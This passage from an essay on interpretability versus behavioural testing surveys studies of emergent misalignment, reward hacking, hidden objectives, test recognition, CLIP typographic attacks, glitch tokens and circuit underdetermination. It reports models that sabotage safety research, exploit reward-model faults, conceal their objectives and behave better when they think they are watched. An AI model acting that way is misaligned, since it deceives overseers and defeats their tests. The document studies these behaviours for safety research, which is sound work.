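The three datasets are also similar, since in each a person asks for advice and gets a harmful answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models trained on less similar data. In one open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised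 them to 15.28%. There may therefore be one direction for bad advice and another for bad code, even though the behaviour that results from both kinds of training is called emergent misalignment.

### Early warning and recovery

Wang and colleagues suggested that the toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active once 5% of the examples were bad. Their misalignment test still gave 0% at that point and detected misalignment only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

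The researchers saw the same pattern in a version of GPT-4o trained on solutions that cheated on coding tests. It scored 0% on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active. In other tests, the model was more willing to remove safety checks and more likely to claim results from tools it could not use. This is suggestive, but it was not a prediction. The researchers ran the extra tests because they suspected that cheating might lead to subtler misconduct, and they could not tell from the feature's rise which kinds to look for. Steering with the toxic persona feature also did not increase the false claims about tools, although steering with a different feature, for deception, did.

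A behavioural experiment in 2026 provided stronger support. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions both as usual and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
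| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared when as little as 5% of the training data was insecure code, the same share at which Wang and colleagues had seen the feature's activation rise. The two groups mixed in different harmless data, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, the match suggests that the feature had responded to a real change in the model that didn't show up in answers to the usual questions. A tester could also have found the change from the model's outputs, but only by thinking of a prompt that resembled the training data. The rise in activation would have been a good reason to keep trying prompts.

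Wang and colleagues also found that the misaligned GPT-4o recovered quickly. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already had, since weakening that persona should take little training. But the idea gave no estimate of how many examples recovery would take, and anyone with the behavioural test could have discovered the recovery by retraining the model and testing it again.

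Later experiments suggested that the recovery was less complete than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conduct. It then did well on the usual questions, but asking for a Python string still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the request. Rao and colleagues first saw a model recover after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which Turner's group had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. The turn appeared the first time they made the model misaligned but not in later rounds of training.

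### Predictions that failed

If misalignment comes from personas learned in pretraining, then training on the kind of text that taught those personas might bring it out. To test this, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the persona features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar difference without training, by putting eight pieces of harmful financial advice in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 32.4% of the time when the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers, but only 0.7% of the time when it appeared as documents. A persona in the text seems to matter much less than evidence that the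 assistant itself has that persona.

The persona account also suggests that steering a model away from the persona during training could prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while training a model on bad medical advice, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions caused no such increase. A direction that controls the behaviour in a finished model therefore did not give the same control during training. Drake and Eberstadt think the persona was only one part of how the model learned the task, so removing it left other harmful solutions in place.

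Li and colleagues did better with a measurement that needs only the original model. They recorded its activations on 822 test prompts and calculated how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to be more malicious on prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This result comes from the layer that worked best, which the researchers could identify only afterwards, but many other layers showed the same pattern. A company could use such a measurement to choose test prompts before it fine-tunes a model.

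### Persona, erosion or resemblance

The strongest alternative to the persona account is that fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of a Qwen model: the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The assistant gave a harmful answer a low probability, while the other two gave it similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani concluded that the harmful behaviour was already present in the pretrained model and had re-emerged.

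Erosion of safety training probably explains part of the change, but two findings count against it as the main cause. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning it on bad advice still made it broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far the same models drifted back towards the pretrained model and how far they moved towards the persona. The drift was large, but only the movement towards the persona was specific to misaligned models.

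Li and colleagues object to the persona account for another reason. They compared fine-tuned models with models simply told to be evil. The fine-tuned models were most malicious on prompts that resembled their training data, but the models told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Fine-tuning therefore does not replace the assistant with a villain in every conversation, but the model may still adopt a persona in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

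The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code in two ways. Adjusting a small set of added weights made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, while adjusting all the weights made only 0.3% misaligned and moved the model slightly away from the persona. None of the three explanations would have predicted this from the data alone.

### Misalignment from learned cheating

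Companies don't deliberately train commercial chatbots to write insecure code, but they do train models on tasks with imperfect scoring. A model may then learn reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

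The same group found a remedy, inoculation prompting, that resembles the teaching control. They stated in the training prompt that the bad behaviour was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with an open Llama model. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that in ordinary fine-tuning, inoculation can leave misalignment that returns when a later prompt resembles the inoculation prompt.

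Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A broad set of behavioural tests had suggested that the model held the new belief, but they were misleading about how it would respond to further training.

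### What each line of work could have found alone

Wang and colleagues used a known behaviour both to choose their prompts and to judge the effects of steering. They also tried comparing activations on the training data alone, without using the behaviour to choose prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone reading that list might have wondered why training on code had strengthened a feature for villains, and then asked the model about something other than code. But few people would have examined the model so closely if they thought it had only learned to write bad code. In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, most of the 200 features that rose furthest were unrelated to alignment.

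Without the internal research, people would still know about the controls, the recovery, the prompts that bring misalignment back and the effect of inoculation. They would probably also have the persona hypothesis, since Betley and colleagues had already mentioned a "malicious persona" and descriptions of such personas appeared in the reasoning models' written reasoning. But the hypothesis would be much harder to test. A model's statement that it is playing a villain might be just another misaligned output, whereas steering showed that strengthening a feature for such characters is enough to produce the behaviour. People would also have little reason to suspect that training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code may change a model in different ways, since both lead to similar answers.

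## Behaviours first found or predicted from the inside

Researchers saw emergent misalignment in a model's answers before they looked for its cause. Supporting mechanism-first work requires discoveries made in the opposite order, in which something odd inside a network led people to a behaviour they had not known about. The toxic persona feature is a partial example, because it became more active before the usual test detected any misalignment. So are the features for familiar names, which researchers used to make a model invent facts. Other cases are clearer, though in some of them someone who only tested outputs could have found the same thing just as easily.

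### A neuron for spiders and the word "spider"

In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing however it is presented. The most famous responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. One responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Two of the researchers found this neuron by looking through the images that activated each neuron most.

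Another neuron, the finance neuron, responded both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. CLIP classifies an image by scoring how well each of several written labels fits it, so this finding suggested that adding dollar signs to a photograph could make the model choose the wrong label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "poodle" is three times the activity of a dog neuron, and the score for "piggy bank" is twice the activity of the finance neuron. If a photograph of a poodle gives the dog neuron an activity of 2 and the finance neuron 0, "poodle" scores 6 and "piggy bank" scores 0. If dollar signs on the photograph raise the finance neuron's activity to 4, "piggy bank" scores 8 and wins, even though the dog is still visible.

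Tests confirmed the prediction. CLIP classified a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also shows a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. The model gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and pointed out that they require only pen and paper.

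It is less clear that anyone needed to study the neurons to think of the attack. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have tested CLIP with a labelled apple. The neurons were more useful for the dollar-sign attack, because a tester trying to make CLIP classify an image as a piggy bank would probably have written "piggy bank" instead of dollar signs.

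Behavioural experiments also helped clarify what the attack showed. Wording the labels more carefully made the errors much rarer. A model limited to the labels "apple" and "iPod" has no label for an apple with a note on it, so part of the failure came from the test.

Goh's team found other neurons that suggested behaviours to test. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and one neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI argued that such findings could help people anticipate harmful outputs that would otherwise be hard to guess. That seems right for the first two neurons, although one neuron's response does not establish how the whole model will label a picture. Testers already had a reason to check for the third problem, because earlier photo-tagging systems had labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas.

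Reading CLIP's neurons one at a time would not have revealed all of its abilities. When the researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognise that one was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and suspected that the information was spread over many neurons in a more complicated form.

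### Words that a model cannot repeat

The discovery of glitch tokens depended more on the model's internals. Rumbelow and Watkins describe it in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). As part of developing a way to find prompts that produce a chosen output, they sorted the starting vectors of the 50,257 tokens used by GPT-2 and GPT-3 into clusters. Most clusters contained related words, but when the researchers looked for the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same few strange strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

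They first guessed that these tokens had the shortest vectors, which was wrong. Their next guess was that many of them lay unusually close to the average of all the vectors. For a token $t$ with starting vector $x_0(t)$, the distance is

$$d(t) = \lVert x_0(t) - \bar{x} \rVert, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{50{,}257} \sum_{s} x_0(s).$$

This guess was correct. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that these tokens near the overall average first drew their attention.

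A web search turned up nothing useful about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as if it were the word "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and tried them on an older GPT-3 model. Repeating a string should have been very easy, but the model produced unrelated words, spelled out nonsense or output statements that it couldn't hear. In one case, it output "You're a jerk" when the prompt asked it to repeat "StreamerBot".

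The likely cause is a difference between the text OpenAI used to choose its tokens and the more carefully filtered text it used to train the models. "SolidGoldMagikarp" appears to be the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where people count upwards one number at a time. If the filter removed such posts, the name would have had its own token but would hardly ever have appeared in the training text, so the model would not have learned how to handle it.

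Rumbelow and Watkins later tested all 50,257 tokens with the same kind of request. GPT-3 repeated the great majority without trouble. They gave the few thousand doubtful ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. About 241 of those were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website", and the other 133 or so were truly strange.

An exhaustive behavioural search was therefore possible, and it gave a fuller list than the clusters had. It took one short request per token, asking the model to repeat it, and needed no access to the model's internals. But nobody had thought this worth doing for the whole vocabulary until they saw the odd vectors.

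*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, turned the accidental discovery into a method for finding under-trained tokens. If a token never occurs in training, training doesn't adjust its vector in any particular way, so the vector tends to stay unusually small or to resemble those of tokens known to be unused. Land and Bartolo used such signs to rank a model's tokens by how likely they were to be under-trained, then prompted the model to repeat the top candidates.

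For one model, OLMo, they also checked the whole vocabulary, which makes it possible to see how good the ranking was.

| Tokens tested in OLMo | Number tested | Confirmed as glitch tokens | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top candidates from the weights | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All tokens | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

The ranking found roughly 92% of the glitch tokens with about 2% of the prompts. It missed 16, and more than four in five of its candidates were harmless, so a tester could use the weights to narrow the search but not to determine which tokens would fail. The saving is modest for a single model with 50,000 tokens, but it matters more when checking many models with larger vocabularies or testing each token in more than one way.

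This is probably the clearest case of predicting a network's behaviour from its internals. The researchers made predictions about thousands of separate items before testing them, and could count how many were wrong. The behaviour is also very simple: everyone knows what repeating a word involves, so Rumbelow and Watkins could recognise a failure at once. A strange vector for a less obvious function would have been much harder to follow up.

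### Bible verses and decimals

In 2024 many chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studied this error in a small Llama model with Monitor, a tool that groups active neurons by the text they respond to. Some of the active neurons responded to the September 11 attacks and others to Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.8 if the numbers are read as dates or as verses. When the researchers switched these neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

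People had already noticed the error in the model's answers, and the internal work added an unexpected guess about its cause. If dates and Bible verses mislead the model, it should do worse at comparing 9.8 with 9.11 than 409.8 with 409.11, because no year has 409 months and no book of the Bible has 409 chapters. A tester could easily run hundreds of such comparisons without access to the neurons.

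She would have trouble interpreting the result, though, because the same pattern of errors would fit a model that represented the numbers as software versions, which also run from 9.8 to 9.11 and rarely reach 409. Silencing the neurons for verses, dates and software one group at a time would separate these causes better, though still roughly.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one token at a time, so one might expect it to choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this, with features for the rhyme and for the meaning combining at the last moment. In their example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the model wrote the second line as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

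The attribution graph contradicted them. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features also influenced words in the middle of the line. For example, the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write the comparison that begins with "like", so that the line led sensibly to its last word.

The researchers then tested the idea by changing the plan. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while activating one for "green" changed the likely last word when done at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. It usually rewrote the line to lead up to that word, so that a couplet about a helpful bot called Claude ended "Who loved to chat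 like a rabbit."

These experiments show that the features can determine how a line ends, but they are weaker evidence of how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may sometimes write without planning.

Planning is a claim about mechanism, but it can also be tested through behaviour, without a replacement model. A researcher could write two first lines with almost the same meaning, one ending in "grab it" and the other in "eat it all", and collect many second lines for each. The openings of the two sets should differ if the model plans its rhymes, because they lead to different words, and should be much the same if it improvises. The test would be easy to run but would need careful controls, since small differences in rhythm or meaning could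 also change the openings. It also would not identify the word the model was planning to use. The internal method gave a more specific answer, and the researchers who used it had expected to find improvisation.

### Sums in unexpected places

Lindsey and colleagues found another behaviour by accident in the same study. While investigating how the model added 36 and 59, they identified a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. They then looked at other texts in which the feature was active and found that many contained no arithmetic problem.

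One was a scientific paper's reference list, which included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 should carry the year $1959 + 36 = 1995$, which the model predicted. Another was a table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at six minutes past the hour, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

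The researchers confirmed that the feature contributed to the citation. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. A tester could have shown from outside that the model gets such years right, but might have assumed that it had memorised the reference. To rule this out, she could invent a journal, state when it began and ask for the year of volume 36. That test is easy to run, but the hard part was suspecting that a model might add numbers to complete a citation, and the researchers got that idea from the feature.

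Research on the same model also produced a prediction about languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used largely the same features for the main step, with separate features for the language of the answer. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then used English prompts to find features for synonyms and swapped them in for the antonym features. The model gave a synonym in whichever language it was writing, though the researchers had to activate the features much more strongly than usual.

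Anthropic inferred that Claude could learn something in one language and use it in another. This goes further than the antonym experiment, which used words the model already knew in all three languages. Fine-tuning the model on invented facts in French and then asking about them in Chinese would test the inference directly. A researcher interested in bilingual people might have thought of the same test without seeing any of the model's features.

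### Searching for a hidden objective

In most of these cases, one group looked inside a model and judged for itself how much that had helped. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, set up something closer to a contest, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believed preference models reward. This included exploiting faults the researchers had invented, such as preference models rewarding chocolate in recipes. The model also exploited invented faults that its training had described but never rewarded it for exploiting.

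Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The benefit of having the weights is hard to separate from the benefit of having the training data, which contained documents describing the faults and could be read without examining activations. Only one team lacked this access, so differences in skill or luck could also have mattered.

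The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with behavioural attacks and searches of the data. To attribute their success to the internals alone, the organisers would have needed to give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights.

A follow-up study found a behavioural method that the fourth team might have used. A chat model learns to write the assistant's replies, but it can also write the user's next message. The model hid what it knew about the faults when writing as the assistant but revealed a good deal of it when writing as the user. This method needs more control over the prompt's format than many chat services allow, and the researchers already knew the answer, which makes any method look easier. Still, the result makes the failure of the team without internal access weaker evidence that the objective could not be detected from outside.

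### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural researchers discovered, without using activations, that models can recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, on being tested when asked to retrieve a piece of information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify alignment tests and often work out their purpose.

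Misaligned behaviour became more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when researchers weakened its recognition that it was being tested. This suggested that recognising a test changed how the model behaved.

A simple calculation shows why this matters to anyone who starts from behaviour. Let $r$ be the share of conversations that a model takes for tests, $p_1$ the rate of misconduct in those and $p_0$ the rate in the rest. The overall rate is

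$$p = r\,p_1 + (1-r)\,p_0.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 0% of the time when it thinks it is being tested ($p_1$) and 8% of the time when it doesn't ($p_0$). If it recognises every test ($r = 1$), the testers measure 0%, and more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in that wrong number. If it also mistakes one ordinary conversation in ten for a test, its users encounter misconduct 7.2% of the time.

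One behavioural remedy, discarding the transcripts in which the model mentions that it might be in a test, may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared a linear probe for being under evaluation with another language model's scores of what the models wrote. The two agreed only in part, and the agreement varied widely between models, between layers and with how the researchers took the reading. If a probe indicates recognition in 40 of 100 transcripts and the model mentions it in 10 of those, removing the 10 leaves 30 doubtful results.

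The probe also has limits. In several saved versions of the Olmo models, the internal signal was already present after pretraining, grew during fine-tuning on example answers and then stayed about the same. But the effects of steering became stronger at every later stage. Two versions of a model could therefore give the same probe reading even though the direction affected one more, and only an intervention would show the difference.

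A probe may also respond to features that merely accompany tests, such as tidy formatting or an implausible story. To check this, a researcher would need ordinary requests that have these features and tests that lack them. Such tests would also improve the behavioural evidence, because a model's behaviour in a test is a better guide to its behaviour in normal use when it cannot tell the two apart. The probe could help the researcher check whether the model can tell them apart, since the model's output may not show this.

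## Whether a behaviour picks out one mechanism

Two chatbots can pass a safety test with identical answers, one because it behaves well and the other because it recognises the test. Mechanism-first researchers conclude from cases like this that behaviour alone cannot reveal how a system works. Behaviour-first researchers argue from the same point that if different circuits can produce one behaviour, as in owls and gerbils, then finding one circuit does not explain the behaviour in general. Both arguments appeal to underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. How much this matters depends on how many explanations remain and whether their differences affect anything people want to know.

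### Pictures or statements in the mind

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what the mind stores when someone imagines an object. Some thought it stores something like a picture, and others thought it stores propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight attacks the king". John Anderson concluded in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle the question.

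He argued that a representation predicts behaviour only together with the processes that operate on it, so a different process can make up for a different representation. Suppose one theory holds that the mind stores $r$ and changes it by a process $P$, and that a function $f$ translates $r$ into another format without losing information. A rival theory can hold that the mind stores $f(r)$ and changes it by

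$$P' = f \circ P \circ f^{-1},$$

which translates back into the first format, applies $P$ and translates again. Both theories then predict the same behaviour.

People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when the angle between the drawings is larger. A picture theorist can say that the mind rotates an image through all the angles in between. A proposition theorist can say that the mind stores the angle as a number and adds one degree at a time. If each step takes the same time, the two theories predict the same reaction times.

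Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusion, because differences in representation can affect performance. For instance, the rival theory above has to translate twice at every step. If translating takes time or introduces errors, the two theories predict different reaction times or different mistakes. Defenders of the rival theory could assume that translation is instant and perfect, but they would need a reason to believe this.

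Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice of mechanism, and he made an exception for decisive physiological data. His argument is therefore a reason both to be modest about behavioural experiments and to look inside the brain.

### Twenty million stomach circuits

A few nerve cells drive the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified circuit with three cells and seven connections, or synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, chose five or six versions of each cell, and ran every combination:

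$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each cell's burst of firing.

| Simulated circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 successful circuits included every combination of cells. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero (no synapse) to the maximum tested, so even a detailed description of the rhythm was not enough to infer much about them. But the rhythm did constrain the seventh synapse, which was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real animals. The speed of the rhythm also narrowed down which version of the pacemaker cell a circuit could have.

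These are simulations, so they show what could produce the rhythm, not how much real animals vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question the conclusion about real circuits. The basic result seems to hold in other simulations. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, circuits with very similar rhythms covered more than 94% of the allowed range on seven of 15 parameters.

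Whether the successful circuits have different mechanisms depends partly on the question being asked. In many of them, one cell inhibits another, which fires when the inhibition ends. That may be enough to explain why the cells take turns firing. But predicting the effect of a drug that weakens one synapse requires knowing the actual synaptic strengths.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that do modular addition are easier to compare, because researchers can train many of them to give perfect answers. Some appear to add by rotation, as in Nanda and colleagues' study of grokking. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in networks trained on the same sums.

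Both methods place numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Pairs with the same sum share a line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. But if the numbers are far apart on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which line the point is on.

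If each step of 1 covers an angle $w$, the scores for a possible answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The table gives the score for the correct answer to four sums that all come to 4 on a clock face.

| Sum | Steps between the numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
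| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A trained network combines several circles, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Both kinds of network can therefore get every sum right, so a tester couldn't tell them apart by counting correct answers, but could by also recording the scores. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the numbers, while in their Clock network it mostly did not.

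Later researchers disputed whether these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. The activations of the supposed Clock network formed the same disc shape as those of the Pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes one abstract algorithm to both, but acknowledges "low level differences".

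The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm includes. Two networks can share a general procedure and still assign different levels of confidence to their answers for 11 + 5. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a good case that the procedure is shared, but they still have to explain why the two networks' scores differed.

### Counting explanations in a tiny network

Zhong and colleagues compared explanations of different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

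In networks that compute XOR, researchers found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical operation. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these involve different intermediate steps. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543.

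Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total, so adding interventions did not narrow the explanations to one either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But it rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 interpretations for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five.

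Some of these explanations might fail a stricter test. A circuit can work on its own even when the full network relies on other neurons, so researchers could also require evidence that the omitted neurons don't matter. Méloux and colleagues suggest such a requirement, though they doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough. It is also unclear how far the counts apply to language models, which must produce far more varied behaviour but also have far more neurons.

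### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can change a model's output in the expected way without acting on the mechanism that the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for a form of activation patching that copies only one direction in activation space from one run to another.

Consider a network, similar to one of their examples, that should output its input $x$. Its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and it computes its output as

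$$y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network's output depends only on the third neuron, because the network doesn't use the first and the second is always 0. With an input of 1 the neurons are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5).

A researcher now runs the network on 1 and patches in the direction (1, 1, 0) from the run on 5. This adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching either neuron by itself would have left the output unchanged, because the network ignores the first and the second is normally silent. Patching the combined direction changes the output because the difference in the first neuron between the two runs now activates the second. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input to the output.

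Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models, and suggested that these effects help explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to where researchers can edit a fact. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in a 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues was that an explanation found this way can still help researchers predict and control the model. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn how the model works when nobody is intervening.

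Sparse autoencoders can also mislead by finding interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained them on transformers with random weights. An automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network's activations still reflect patterns in the text. Each token has its own starting vector, for instance, so an autoencoder could find a feature for the word "owl" in a network that does nothing useful with that word.

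Two sets of features can get similar average ratings and still differ in kind, so the result does not mean that trained models' features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing trained models' features with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to a word is much less informative than one that responds to, say, deception in several languages. Interventions would also help, because changing a feature in a random network could not disrupt an ability the network does not have.

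### Who gets the drink?

The best-known circuit in a language model concerns sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gets this right. Their circuit has 26 heads and works roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
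2. Others pass this information to the last position, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it.

When the researchers disabled the three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. A researcher relying on this ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. Someone who watched only the output would have had even less reason to suspect that the model had switched to different heads.

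The circuit also depends on how the researchers described the behaviour. They measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose "Mary" scores 15, "John" 11 and "the" 13. If removing a component lowers both names' scores by 3, the difference is still 4, so the component seems irrelevant, even though the model's top choice is now "the". A circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" can therefore leave out components that a circuit for producing "Mary" would need.

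Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example exposes another gap. Both names have then appeared twice, and the three-step account no longer explains how the model could choose between them. Wang's group found that GPT-2 small made more mistakes on such sentences but still usually answered "Mary". Nainani and colleagues later found, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), that the model reused the same heads for these sentences, so the circuit was more general than the three-step account of it.

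Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how much of the full model's performance remains when they ablate everything else. Wang's group reported 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores can change greatly with seemingly minor choices, such as whether researchers remove whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether they replace the activations with an average or with activations from another sentence.

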